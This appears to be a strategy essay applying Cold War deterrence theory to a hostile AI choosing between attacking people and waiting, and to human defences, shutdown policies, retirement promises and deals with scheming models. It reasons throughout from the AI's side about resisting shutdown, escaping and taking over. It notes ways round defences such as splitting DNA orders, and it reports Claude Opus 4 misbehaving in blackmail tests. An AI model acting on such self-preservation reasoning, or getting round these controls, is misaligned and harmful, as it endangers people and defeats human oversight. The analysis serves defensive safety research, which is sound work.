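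That margin is small. If two systems in a hundred were hostile instead of one, the figure would be 3.7%, and people would want to shut the system down even though it had passed the second test. Tests of AI models may also share blind spots, in which case repeating them adds little.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

A radar crew can catch more attacks only by raising more false alarms. In Schelling's model of this dilemma, each side sets its warning system to minimise its expected losses.

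The table applies this to the human side, with the same values as before. It assumes that a hostile system attacks and wins unless people catch it.

| Setting | Hostile systems caught | Harmless systems flagged | Expected loss if 1% are hostile | Expected loss if 10% are hostile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 50% | 0.5% | 0.52 | 5.11 |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| Sensitive | 99% | 30% | 0.62 | 0.84 |

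When people think 1% of systems are hostile, the middle setting is best. If an alarming incident raises their estimate to 10%, they do better with the sensitive setting, and the share of harmless systems they flag rises from 5% to 30%.

In Schelling's model, the total chance of an unwarranted attack is q = A + B − AB, where A is the chance of an attack that would have happened anyway and B is the chance of a false alarm. Suppose an AI with no plans to attack already faces a 20% chance of routine replacement, so A is 0.2. Its q is 0.24 with the middle setting and 0.44 with the sensitive one. An AI closer to its critical risk is more dangerous, which gives people a reason to make the setting more sensitive again.

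The AI might also mistake a harmless event for the start of a shutdown, such as a sudden loss of network access while an engineer replaces a cable. If it becomes more afraid of missing a real shutdown, it will act on weaker signs.

Schelling found that when two sides each adjust their warning system in this way, they end up with more false alarms than either wants. Each side would gain from making its system less sensitive only if the other did the same. If both sides were equally likely to attack deliberately and had to have identical systems, they would do best with no warning systems.

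That conclusion doesn't transfer well to AI. When one side is much more likely to attack deliberately, the other can be better off with some warning system, and people who suspect an AI of planning a takeover will surely want one. An agreement to make warning systems less sensitive would also be hard to enforce because, as Schelling points out, their sensitivity depends partly on how long somebody will wait to be sure in an emergency, which outsiders can't observe.

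Schelling suggests spending money on better systems instead, including the other side's. A rich country might pay to improve its rival's radar, because it suffers if the rival mistakes a seagull for a bomber. The equivalent for an AI would be reliable information about when people were and weren't about to shut it down. This would prevent attacks based on misreadings, but it would also warn the AI about every shutdown people intended. He adds that not all technical improvements are stabilising, because some would lead their owners to choose settings with more false alarms.

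### Announced retraining or replacement

Announcing that a model will be replaced raises q towards 1 but does not change F. If q rises from 0.4 to 0.9 in the base example, the value of waiting falls from 36 to 6, while attacking is still worth 30. The AI also learns how long it has left. Faster removal also brought attacks forward in the timing example, although it reduced the number of takeovers by any one AI.

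Developers could instead cut the system's access to networks and tools before they announce anything. With q at 0.9, the AI would still wait if a strike's chance of success were below 6%. Keeping the chance that low is hard when the system runs part of a company's business until the day it is retired.

The AI might also respond by escaping. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a scenario in which a model doesn't trust any successor it might design, and escapes instead. Its developers' employees alert the public, and commentators begin to say people are at war with a network of rogue agents. Escaping needn't harm anyone, but people would have trouble telling it from the start of an attack, and their critical risk would be only a few percent.

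An announcement provokes the AI more when the AI expects to lose more. Retraining that changed one habit but left most of its goals alone might give S a value of 30 instead of 0. Waiting would then be worth at least 30 even if retraining were certain, so the AI would never gain by attacking. This holds only if people treat an AI more harshly after a failed attack. If they gave it the same mild retraining, failure would also be worth 30, and attacking would be worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 30 = 51.

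### Deletion as a punishment

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening penalties, the law's usual way of discouraging violence, wouldn't work on a misaligned AI. A person who obeys the law can normally expect to stay out of prison, but people have reason to shut down or retrain a misaligned AI just for having the wrong goals. If the AI already expects the worst people can do to it, threatening the same after an attack gives it no further reason to hold back.

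This is right about an AI that is sure of deletion, but less convincing when the AI has a good chance of being left alone. Suppose q is 0.2, so that waiting is worth 48. If people let the AI carry on as before after a failed attack, attacking would be worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 48, or about 64, and the AI would attack. If they deleted it instead, attacking would be worth 30 and it would wait. The threat of deletion therefore deters an AI that expects to escape deletion by behaving well, and people weaken that threat each time they delete a system for some other reason.

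Punishing small offences with deletion is especially risky. Schelling warned that if an enemy has decided to ignore a threat of all-out retaliation, the threat gives it every reason to begin with an all-out attack. Suppose an AI has copied files it was told to leave alone, and thinks there is a 70% chance people will find out. If they delete systems for any breach, waiting is worth 0.3 × 60 = 18, and the AI does better by attacking. If they respond with a retraining that the AI values at 40, waiting is worth 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 46, and it waits. Schelling compares this to a trapped lion, which will fight unless it has some tolerable way out.

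People could threaten something worse than deletion, such as building a second AI to undo everything the first had achieved. If the first AI valued that outcome at −20, F would fall from 30 to 16 and its critical risk would rise to 0.73. But carrying out the threat would gain people very little and might create another dangerous system, so the AI would have good reason to doubt that they would do it.

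Punishment may not work on some AIs. Generous and colleagues note that deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive a threat, weigh the consequences and change its behaviour. They expect economic sanctions, legal liability and perhaps even force to lose their effect on an AI that can copy itself and obtain its own computers and energy. Punishment also requires people to know who attacked them, and Generous and colleagues warn that AI could help an attacker spread false information about who was responsible.

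A threat that discourages attack still relies on an implied promise not to carry it out if the AI complies. Schelling thought that too great an ability to strike by surprise could undermine this promise, because the other side might attack to avoid being disarmed. Developers who can delete a model in seconds without warning have an extreme form of that ability.

### Destroying data centres and cutting networks

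If an AI had spread around the world, switching off one company's servers wouldn't stop it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone, with worldwide effect. It covers only the most extreme emergencies, in which an AI threatens people on a huge scale and can operate without them.

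| Option | How it would work | Main obstacle | Cost to people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions high above the ground damage electronics below | Buildings shield much of the equipment | Ruined power and communications, and possibly nuclear retaliation |
| Internet shutdown | Operators disable the systems that direct traffic, or disconnect cables and exchanges | The internet has many alternative routes | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and infrastructure |
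| Specialised AI tools | Programs take over the rogue AI's computing power, or hunt it down and remove it | Tools strong enough to win may be hard to control | Less direct damage, but the tools could become a new threat |

Vermeer estimates that strong effects from one explosion would cover about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the world's land with the pulse would take about 150 warheads. Even there, a windowless building with metal siding would cut the field inside to a tenth of its strength. Other nuclear powers might see the explosions as the start of a war and fire back.

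Shutting down the internet's address book looks somewhat easier. Twelve organisations run the root servers that help translate website names into numerical addresses, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. But many networks keep their own copies of the records, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean disabling more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, plus satellites and private links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove it without using the internet.

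Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other options, though they are highly speculative. A program built to hunt the rogue AI could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to take computing power wherever it could find it. But the restrictions that kept the program under human control might also make it lose. He concludes that existing options are unlikely to be reliable, which makes prevention and advance planning more important.

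These plans have little effect on the AI's choice in the base example, partly because they would do people so much harm. Suppose that wrongly using one would reduce the value of peace from 100 to 40. Even if the plan were certain to stop an attack, people would need to be 60% sure that one was coming before using it. If the plan had only a 50% chance of working, they would need to be 75% sure. Such plans therefore give a quiet AI little reason to raise its q, unlike a shutdown that does little harm and that people would order on a 2% suspicion. F doesn't fall much either, since the AI can see that the plans may fail.

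S might fall, because a successful pulse would also destroy copies that would have survived an ordinary shutdown. In an earlier example, copies that survived both a shutdown and a failed attack made the AI more willing to strike. Removing them from both outcomes would make it more willing to wait. But if the AI had shielded machines or good backups, a pulse could hurt people more than the AI, and the AI might then want people to use one.

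Vermeer says that authorities who could identify specific targets would probably do better with narrower measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres. His assessment did not cover these local measures or attempts to deter or persuade an AI. Officials would have to make these choices under great pressure. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A government that had never rehearsed such a decision might hesitate to cut power to one building but rush into a much more harmful measure.

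### Sabotage between rival states

Governments may also threaten each other's AI projects. Under a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, a country that saw a rival racing towards superintelligence would sabotage the project, and fear of sabotage would keep both from racing. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power to an American superintelligence, a 60% chance that it would then delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three happening is about 25%.

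Such sabotage would hit an AI whatever its intentions, so the AI can't reduce the danger by behaving well, and its developer can't promise it safety. The AI also can't easily predict when an attack will come. Delaney notes that no clear threshold marks when a project becomes intolerable to a rival, and the possible attacks range from hacking to missiles and nuclear explosions.

But sabotage need not raise q for every AI. A cyberattack that ruins the training of next year's model may keep this year's model in service for longer, which gives this year's model more reason to wait. A missile that destroys the data centre where an AI runs gives that AI less reason to wait. The early, milder forms of sabotage that Delaney considers most likely would mainly affect training and the equipment it needs, so they could raise or lower q for an AI already in use.

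The owner's response may matter more. It could move its computers underground or spread training across many sites, which Delaney lists as ways to keep racing under attack. That would lower the risk from foreign missiles, but it could also make it harder for the owner to switch off its own AI, which would raise F. Delaney suggests that supporters of mutual sabotage would instead build data centres in remote places and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what was going on and interfere without killing many people. The weaker security could also help an AI escape.

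Mutual sabotage would also give an AI a new method of attack. Schelling mentions Arthur Lee Burns's work on wars that a third party provokes between two others through an act of unclear origin. An AI that could fake an attack by one country on another's data centres might weaken both without fighting either. This is conjecture, but the tactic would be more tempting if each country had already announced that it was prepared to attack the other's computers.

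### The case for firm shutdown

A policy that provokes some attacks can still be the safer one, because hostile AIs that people leave alone may take over later. In a hundred separate hypothetical cases, each with one hostile AI like the one in the base example, people using the slower trigger shut down 40 of the AIs, and the other 60 remain in place. With the quick trigger, all 100 attack and 20 succeed. The quick trigger therefore leads to fewer takeovers if more than 20 of the 60 AIs left in place under the slower trigger would eventually take over.

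The comparison also assumes that every AI notices the change and responds to it. Suppose only half do. Fifty AIs then attack and 10 succeed, while people shut down 35 of the other 50 and leave 15 in place. The quick trigger now leads to fewer takeovers if more than about 22% of the AIs left in place would eventually take over. If no AI responds to the threat, the quick trigger is better however small that share is, because it leaves 30 hostile AIs running instead of 60. Experiments with threats haven't yet shown how models respond to different values of q, so nobody knows which case is closest to the truth.

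These counts leave out people killed in failed attacks and the loss of useful systems that people shut down by mistake. However, each failed attack would also expose a hostile AI and might show people how to recognise others. The argument for firmness seems strong while AIs have little chance of winning. If an attack had a 5% chance of success, the base AI would wait unless q were above about 0.92, and it would nearly always lose if it did attack.

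A firm threat needs the means to carry it out. Suppose a company announces that it will shut down any suspicious model, but each shutdown takes a week of meetings. The announcement might raise q to 0.7, as in the quick-trigger example, while leaving the chance of a successful attack at 30%. The AI would then strike at once, with better odds than if the company had bought a faster shutdown switch and said nothing.

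## Which defences make a strike less worthwhile?

People can also discourage an attack by making it likely to fail, without threatening the AI. Strategists call this deterrence by denial. In the base example, coexistence is worth 60 to the AI and a takeover is worth 100. Cutting the AI's chance of taking over from 30% to 10% lowers F, the value of striking first, from 30 to 10. The critical risk rises from 0.5 to 0.83, so an AI that puts q, the probability of a human strike, at 0.7 now waits.

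Blocking one method of attack achieves much less if the AI has others. Suppose it has three methods, with chances of success of 30%, 25% and 20%. If people block the best one, the AI can use the second, and the critical risk rises only to 0.58. To raise it to 0.83, people have to reduce all three chances to 10%.

### Surviving the first move

Ellsberg preferred submarines to exposed missiles because they lowered the enemy's F without making an American first strike much stronger. A hand-operated water pump seems to pass the same test, because it would make a city's water harder for an AI to cut off and nobody can use it to delete an AI. A button that shuts down every data centre in the country might lower F too, but, more like the exposed missiles, it would also make a human first strike much stronger.

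A force meant to strike back must do more than survive an attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1959) listed six requirements: the force had to run in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there and destroy its target. Missile submarines were good at surviving but might never receive the order, because an enemy could jam long-distance signals or destroy the centres that sent them.

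An AI gains less from striking first if people can still govern, communicate and respond afterwards. Suppose they have to survive the strike, agree on a response, reach the AI's machines and stop them. With a 90% chance at each stage, they succeed about 66% of the time. If the chance at one stage drops to 30% and the others stay at 90%, they succeed only about 22% of the time.

An off switch helps only with the last stage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a switch works well on a model running on known machines but may not stop a process that has spread across several organisations or supports essential services.

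Some strategists want to revive the Cold War emphasis on survival for the AI race between states. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making America's AI industry more resilient, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) applies the idea to a hostile AI and argues that a resilient society would deter it by making a takeover harder to plan. Nobody has tested whether an AI would respond this way.

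### Power and water that can run by hand

In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which restored it within about six hours. They could do this because the grid still had manual switches and people who knew how to use them.

The American cybersecurity agency CISA now wants utilities to prepare for something similar. In May 2026 it launched CI Fortify, a programme that the American Hospital Association (2026) says covers backups, deliberate disconnection and practice in switching to manual systems. According to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*, operators should assume that phones, internet and suppliers may be unreliable, and that attackers may already have some access to the networks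 that control their equipment.

In July, CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) followed with detailed guidance. Under this guidance, an operator first identifies the smallest set of systems it needs to deliver its service, then maps every connection between them and other networks, and builds points where staff can physically cut those connections. In the guide's example, an imaginary electricity company cuts its connections in five steps: remote access for staff working elsewhere, remote access from its own premises, all links to its office networks, less important links to other control networks, and finally every remaining link.

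The guidance recommends that tests isolate all the vital systems at the same time, because testing one alone may not reveal what it depends on. A control room might rely on the office network for something as minor as the correct time. The guidance also recommends keeping a paper copy of the plan. Isolation has risks, since cut-off systems miss security updates and staff may bring in malicious software on the memory sticks they use to move data. Some services can't isolate themselves completely because their sites are too far apart or their work depends on the internet.

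CI Fortify is mainly a response to hostile states and criminals, although the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* mentions advanced AI as one thing making attackers more capable. The law firm alert *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) notes that CI Fortify is voluntary.

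Utilities are becoming harder to run by hand, and manual controls are of little use once nobody knows how to operate them. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to gradually displace infrastructure workers, leaving people fewer chances to step in. They warn that safeguards will become much more expensive to add later.

In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Steffenson suggests designing systems so that hacking can't cause the worst failures, a remedy that needs fewer people. For example, a mechanical valve can release dangerous pressure whatever commands the software sends to the pumps. This seems especially suitable against an AI that is better at hacking than its opponents, because people don't have to out-hack it to keep a pipe from bursting.

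Steffenson also explains that companies put off such work because connecting everything is cheap and profitable, while the value of resilience is hard to measure until a disaster happens. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that the same defences would work against human attackers, which is one argument for paying for them anyway.

### Backups and shared authority

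In 2017 the malicious program NotPetya wiped almost all of the roughly 150 servers that controlled access to the shipping company Maersk's network. The servers were backups for one another, so the company lost its backups along with the originals. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the server there offline.

An attacker can often destroy extra copies more cheaply than a defender can add them. Wohlstetter compared a bomber squadron costing perhaps $500 million over five years with the $16 million missile that might destroy it. Defenders are at a greater disadvantage with identical computers, since an attack that works on one will work on the rest at almost no extra cost. A few backups that are offline and different from each other may protect a defender better than a hundred connected ones.

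People also need some way to talk to each other. In the four exercises run by Smith and colleagues, many players doubted that the United States could respond effectively to rogue AI agents that had already spread widely. They wanted secure communications, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a plan written before the crisis. They also looked for actions that would make sense whoever was attacking, such as better protecting military communications and isolating data centres that an attacker might have compromised. These are opinions from people playing roles, so they are better evidence of what officials might find they lack in a crisis than of what would work.

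An AI might try to trick or persuade an official instead of attacking the equipment. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, suggest making this harder by requiring several people to authorise important actions. One method splits a digital key among five people so that any three can use it. If an AI has an independent 20% chance of fooling each person, its chance of fooling at least three is about 6%. It would also have to incapacitate three people to block the key's use. The benefit is smaller if the same argument would convince all five, or if all five rely on the same AI for advice.

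Sharing authority can also mean letting any one of several people act alone, but this is riskier. Suppose five officials can each shut an AI down, and each has a 5% chance per year of doing so by mistake. The yearly chance of a mistaken shutdown is then 23%, compared with 5% if only one official had the power. Wohlstetter saw a similar problem with widely scattered weapons, which were more likely to survive but also made accidents more likely. Requiring three of the five officials to agree would reduce the chance of a mistaken shutdown to about 0.1%, if their mistakes were independent.

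### Limits on what one AI controls

An AI that already runs the power grid needs to seize less for a strike to succeed. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends giving each AI system only the permissions it needs for its task, and warns that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting more.

Gruetzemacher proposes limits that software couldn't remove. Robots' own hardware would stop them working unless people regularly renewed their authorisation. Power stations would have physical shut-offs under human control, and restarting a station would take two people. He presents these as examples that experts would still have to refine.

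Such limits lower F by reducing what an AI could do with a successful break-in. They work less well if copies of one model hold many different jobs. If one model runs the grid for one company, the water supply for another and payments for a third, its copies may have modest permissions in each job but could still do enormous damage if they cooperated. To prevent this, a government would have to look at all three contracts together or require the companies to use different models.

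### Protection against lethal methods

Defences that protect only institutions might make an attack deadlier. In the earlier example, the weaker AI preferred a lethal attack, worth 0.3 × 80 = 24 to it, over a gentler one worth 10.

Suppose protection against pandemics, such as air filters and masks, cuts the lethal method's chance of success from 30% to 10%. That method is then worth 8, so the gentler one becomes the AI's best attack. F falls from 24 to 10, and the critical risk rises from 0.6 to 0.83. Strengthening only computer networks would have left F at 24, so pandemic protection would do more to prevent an attack by this AI.

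*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends work on both the supply chains that lead to such attacks and the response afterwards. For biology, the main supply-chain measure is screening orders for synthetic DNA, in which companies compare each order with known dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious ones. An AI might get around this by disguising the sequence, splitting the order between companies or finding a company that doesn't screen. Gruetzemacher also proposes monitoring the equipment used to engineer organisms.

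The response to a biological attack has to work against a disease nobody has seen before. The first Covid-19 vaccines to complete large trials won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was exceptionally fast, but it would probably be too slow against an attacker who released several diseases at once. Good masks and filtered air can protect people from an airborne disease before anyone has identified it, and could keep the workers who run power stations and deliver food alive and at work.

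Generous and colleagues suggest a distributed system of rapid countermeasures against biological and chemical weapons. They are unsure how well it would work and note that governments are reluctant to spend heavily on threats that may never appear.

Food and clean water matter because an attack on infrastructure can kill people without any weapon. Gruetzemacher thinks food is probably the easiest gap to fill, since researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, though he says no state has acted on their findings. Shared human control of nuclear weapons also directly blocks one way of killing people. Offline backups and limited permissions mostly protect institutions, so they do less to save lives unless people also protect themselves from disease and hunger.

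### What to publish and what to hide

A secret defence can defeat an attack, but a defence can deter one only if the AI knows about it, and publishing it may let the AI find a way around it. The table compares four options using the base example, assuming that AIs' estimates of q are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that an AI that has read all the details can raise its chance of success from 10% to 20%.

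| What people do | Chance of success the AI expects | Actual chance of success | AIs that attack | AIs that take over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build no new defences | 30% | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Build them in secret | 30% | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Publish everything | 20% | 20% | 33% | 7% |
| Publish that they exist, but hide the details | 10% | 10% | 17% | 2% |

Secrecy leads to slightly fewer takeovers than full publication but many more attacks, most of which fail. If failed attacks kill many people, full publication may be better. The last option is best on both counts, but only if the AI believes what people tell it. If a government exaggerates its preparations once, humans and AIs may stop believing its announcements.

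Some defences work almost as well after they are made public. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want safeguards that rest on the limits of mathematics and physics. One of their examples is the one-time pad, which encrypts a message with a random key as long as the message. An AI that knows how the method works still can't read the message without the key, however much computing power it has. Similarly, knowing about a mechanical valve doesn't let an AI operate it over the internet.

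People could publish the fact that they have manual controls, the size of their mask stockpiles, and the results of successful drills. They would have more reason to hide where backups are kept, who shares a key, and any weaknesses that drills exposed. Sharing those weaknesses privately with other utilities would help fix them, but each extra reader makes a leak more likely, especially if utilities use AI to manage their documents.

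### When protection makes people readier to strike

Ellsberg asked how civil defence would affect deterrence but did not settle the question. Shelters would make an enemy attack less terrible for Americans, but they would also make it less dangerous for the United States to strike first, because fewer Americans would die in the retaliation.

The hand-operated grid has the same problem. Suppose people value peace at 100 and suffering an attack at 0. If an AI runs the grid and they can't do without it, shutting it down needlessly might leave them at 80, so they would strike only if they were more than 20% sure of an attack. If they can run the grid by hand, a needless shutdown might leave them at 98, so they would strike if they were more than 2% sure. Gruetzemacher expects a similar effect and welcomes it. He argues that leaders who know their country can cope with losing its infrastructure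 will be more willing to shut it down in an emergency, which makes the threat more credible.

Resilience also has the opposite effect. If good preparation means that an attack would leave people with 50 instead of 0, their critical risk is 2/50, or 4%, so they can investigate for longer. In the earlier testing example, where 2% of systems were hostile, a system that failed the first test and passed the second had a 3.7% chance of being hostile. That is high enough for people with a 2% threshold to shut it down, but well-prepared people would leave it running.

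On balance, manual control still raises this AI's q, but that may be worth accepting. Suppose it raises q from 0.4 to 0.6 and, together with other defences, cuts the chance of takeover from 30% to 10%. The value of waiting then falls from 36 to 24, but the value of attacking falls further, from 30 to 10, so the AI has a stronger reason to wait than before.

Emergency powers over computing are a harder case. Gruetzemacher suggests national authority to shut down AI systems across whole industries and to control who may use computing power. If AIs were interacting in unintended ways, such powers could work like a circuit breaker, briefly cutting the connections and then restoring them. But an AI with no part in the problem could also lose its computers, and he wants the breaker to leave systems disconnected if it fails. Whether these powers raise q much depends on what happens after a shutdown.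 An AI would have much less to fear from a law that allowed only a short pause and required a separate decision before anyone deleted a model than from one that let officials shut it down and delete it at once.

### Unfinished and misjudged defences

Defences take years to build, so announcing them can provoke an early attack, just as announcing better monitoring can. Suppose a more hostile AI values coexistence at only 20. Its chance of taking over is 30% now and will be 50% next year, and it sees a 20% risk of a human strike in between. Attacking now is worth 30, while waiting a year and then attacking is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40, so it waits.

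Now suppose people announce defences that will cut the AI's chance of a successful takeover next year to 10%. The AI would then prefer coexistence to attacking next year, so waiting is worth at most 0.8 × 20 = 16. Attacking now is worth 30, so it attacks at once. This badly timed announcement still reduces the chance of a takeover from 40% to 30%, but the attack comes a year sooner. People could avoid the attack by first taking quick, quiet steps to bring the AI's present chance below 16%, such as removing permissions it doesn't need, and then announcing the other defences.

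An AI may also misjudge finished defences. If they cut its chance of success from 30% to 10% but it still believes the chance is 30%, it will attack as readily as before but fail nine times out of ten. This gives denial an advantage over threats of punishment, which achieve nothing if the AI overestimates its chances, attacks and takes over.

Uncertainty about whether a strike would succeed would deter an AI only if it disliked gambling on unknown odds or had to abandon plans too complicated to work out. Otherwise, an AI that thinks its chance of success is equally likely to be 10% or 50% will treat it as 30%. Gruetzemacher hopes that uncertainty will itself deter an AI. Wohlstetter criticised earlier commentators who relied on uncertainty to deter the Soviet Union, pointing out that an attacker could keep studying the defences and strike when it was least uncertain.

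People may not know how good their defences are either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts to build resilience to AI uneven and largely untested, though it describes some measures, such as plans for responding to cyberattacks, as relatively mature. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring a society's ability to cope with advanced AI by defining the outcome that matters, then finding indicators for the capacities that should produce it. For a water company, the outcome might be how many days it can keep supplying a city after losing every outside connection, which it can measure by cutting those connections in a drill.

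## Can promises and rights make an AI prefer to wait?

Defences make attacking less attractive, but an AI's choice also depends on what it gets by holding back. Threatening to delete an AI if it attacks works only alongside assurance, a credible promise that it will not be harmed if it refrains.

Companies are unlikely to promise never to replace an AI. They could more easily promise it a better retirement, some property of its own, or payment for its help.

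### Storing retired AIs

Suppose people store retired AIs instead of deleting them, and the AI in the base example values storage at 20 because somebody might run it again. Like the surviving copy in the earlier example, storage raises S, the value of being struck first. The critical risk then rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

The promise works only if people still delete an AI that attacks and fails. If they store that AI too, the value of striking first (F) also rises, and the critical risk falls to 0.4, which is worse than with no promise.

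The promise backfires because it is more likely to apply to an AI that attacks than to one that waits. An attack fails 70% of the time, so an attacker has a 70% chance of being stored. An AI that waits is stored only if humans strike, which has probability q. Before the promise, this AI was willing to attack once q passed 50%, and at that point an attacker is still more likely to be stored than an AI that waits. Whatever value replaces the figure of 20, storing attackers along with everyone else lowers the critical risk whenever the AI would rather take over than coexist.

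People will sometimes misjudge who has attacked. The last row of the table shows the case where they fail to recognise a fifth of failed attacks and wrongly delete a tenth of the AIs that never attacked.

| What people promise | S | F | Critical risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 30 | 0.50 |
| To store every AI, including attackers | 20 | 44 | 0.40 |
| To store only AIs that haven't attacked | 20 | 30 | 0.75 |
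| The same, but with mistakes | 18 | 33 | 0.65 |

The condition doesn't have to work perfectly. Deciding what counts as an attack may be harder. An AI that copied itself to an outside server but harmed nobody might keep or lose its protection depending on how people read the promise, and it would have to guess which reading they would choose.

### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic made a promise of this kind in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025). For at least as long as the company exists, it will keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly in-house. It will also interview each model before retiring it and record its preferences, though it does not promise to act on them.

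One of its reasons was safety. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, but it misbehaved when the scenario left it no other option. An interview gives a model a way to object, and storing the model makes its loss less final.

The commitment has no exception for a model that has attacked people. An AI that took it literally and valued storage would be in the second row of the table. It might reasonably guess that Anthropic would make an exception, and an attack that destroyed the company would end the promise anyway. But Anthropic could remove the doubt by adding the exception to the commitment.

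Anthropic made the promise partly in case its models have interests that matter in themselves, and if they do, deleting a model as a punishment looks morally much worse. A two-level promise might protect those interests and still give an AI a reason not to attack. Suppose people store every AI, which is worth 5 to it, but later run only those that never attacked, which is worth 30. Then F is 33.5, S is 30 and the critical risk is 0.88.

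Anthropic has already given one model something like the better retirement. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. When the model asked for a way to share its reflections, the company gave it a newsletter, with weekly essays planned for at least three months. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because users and researchers were fond of it, not to reward restraint, and did not commit to doing the same for other models.

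Anthropic's promise to keep model weights still stood at the end of November 2026, when its *Model deprecations* cited the promise alongside a long list of retirements. Anthropic retired Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in June 2026 and Opus 4.1 in August, and it is due to retire Opus 4.5 in January 2027. Most current models are guaranteed to stay available for only about a year after release. Other companies' promises seem to have been weaker, at least at first. The newsletter post *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* said Anthropic's steps went beyond anything its author had seen at other AI labs.

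With a schedule like this, q is close to 1 over a couple of years, and waiting is worth little more than S. Storage worth 20 would then deter only an AI with less than a 20% chance of taking over, while a retirement worth 40 would deter one with up to a 40% chance. So when replacement is routine, the quality of retirement matters more than anything people say about how long the AI will stay in service.

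Nobody knows what value a real model puts on being stored. An AI that cares only about some result in the outside world gains nothing from it. Starlight (2026) reports in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that many older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement and that newer ones are much less so. If the models' answers predict their behaviour, retirement gives the newer models less reason to attack than it gave the older ones. But Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic, and a model's calm answer may be weak evidence of what it would do.

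### Paying an AI to come forward

A company could also pay a misaligned AI to cooperate. In *Making deals with early schemers*, Julian Stastny and two colleagues consider an AI that secretly works against its developers but is too weak to have much chance of taking over and expects a more capable model to replace it soon. The developers offer to put money into a foundation that will further the AI's interests. In return, the AI shows them how it is misaligned, stops sabotaging their research, and tells them about security holes and any signals that copies use to collude.

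A promised payment is more likely to persuade a weak AI to wait. If an AI has a 1% chance of taking over and faces certain deletion, attacking is worth 1 to it. Suppose people promise it a payment that it values at 10. Even if it thinks there is only a 25% chance that they will pay, the promise is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so waiting is better. The AI in the base example would refuse the same offer even if it trusted people completely, because attacking is worth 30 to it.

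The weak AI could instead help a later AI take over, for example by leaving flaws in the company's software. But this benefits the weak AI only if the later AI wins and then does something for it in return, which the later AI can't promise in advance. Stastny and colleagues compare the weak AI to someone in a besieged city who considers betraying it in the hope that the conquerors will be grateful, which has had mixed results for those who tried it.

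The foundation would hold most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the bargain. Delayed payment suits a patient AI but is useless to one that wants its reward now. It also gives the patient AI a stake in people remaining in control, because another AI that overthrew them might not honour the debt.

Negotiating is dangerous for the AI because it may reveal its hostility and get nothing, while people keep the information. By default, it will also forget the conversation, so it may not know in its other work that it made a deal. Under the proposal, the company would compensate the AI for admitting its misalignment, then train it on documents describing the agreement.

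*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is less optimistic about how much there is to trade. A deal needs gains for both sides, and each side must trust the other enough. These factors roughly multiply, so a deal fails if any one of them is zero. AI progress may also be so fast that there is hardly any time when a deal makes sense, because a company might go almost directly from controlling its AI without compensating it to facing one too powerful to be satisfied by anything the company could offer.

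The taxonomy favours deals that both sides can complete soon. People can check at once whether an AI has given them evidence of its own misalignment, but they can't easily check whether it will keep a promise not to attempt a takeover. Near-term deals look more practical but achieve less. They can reveal a hostile AI or a weakness in the defences without making anyone safe from the next AI.

### Why an AI might not believe a promise

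An AI can't inspect the disk where its weights are supposed to be stored. Its developers control nearly everything it sees, and people routinely lie to AI systems in tests, as Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out. The blackmail experiments, for example, used made-up emails about a fictional executive. A model that has learned about such tests has good reason to suspect that a generous offer is another test.

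If only 5% of the offers an AI might see are genuine, storage worth 20 adds just 1 to S, and the critical risk rises only from 0.5 to 0.51.

Lukas Finnveden suggests a remedy in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*. A company would announce a special phrase, the "honesty string", and promise never to deceive a model in a message containing it. Models would learn about the phrase from their training data. The company would block the phrase from any message it hadn't verified as honest.

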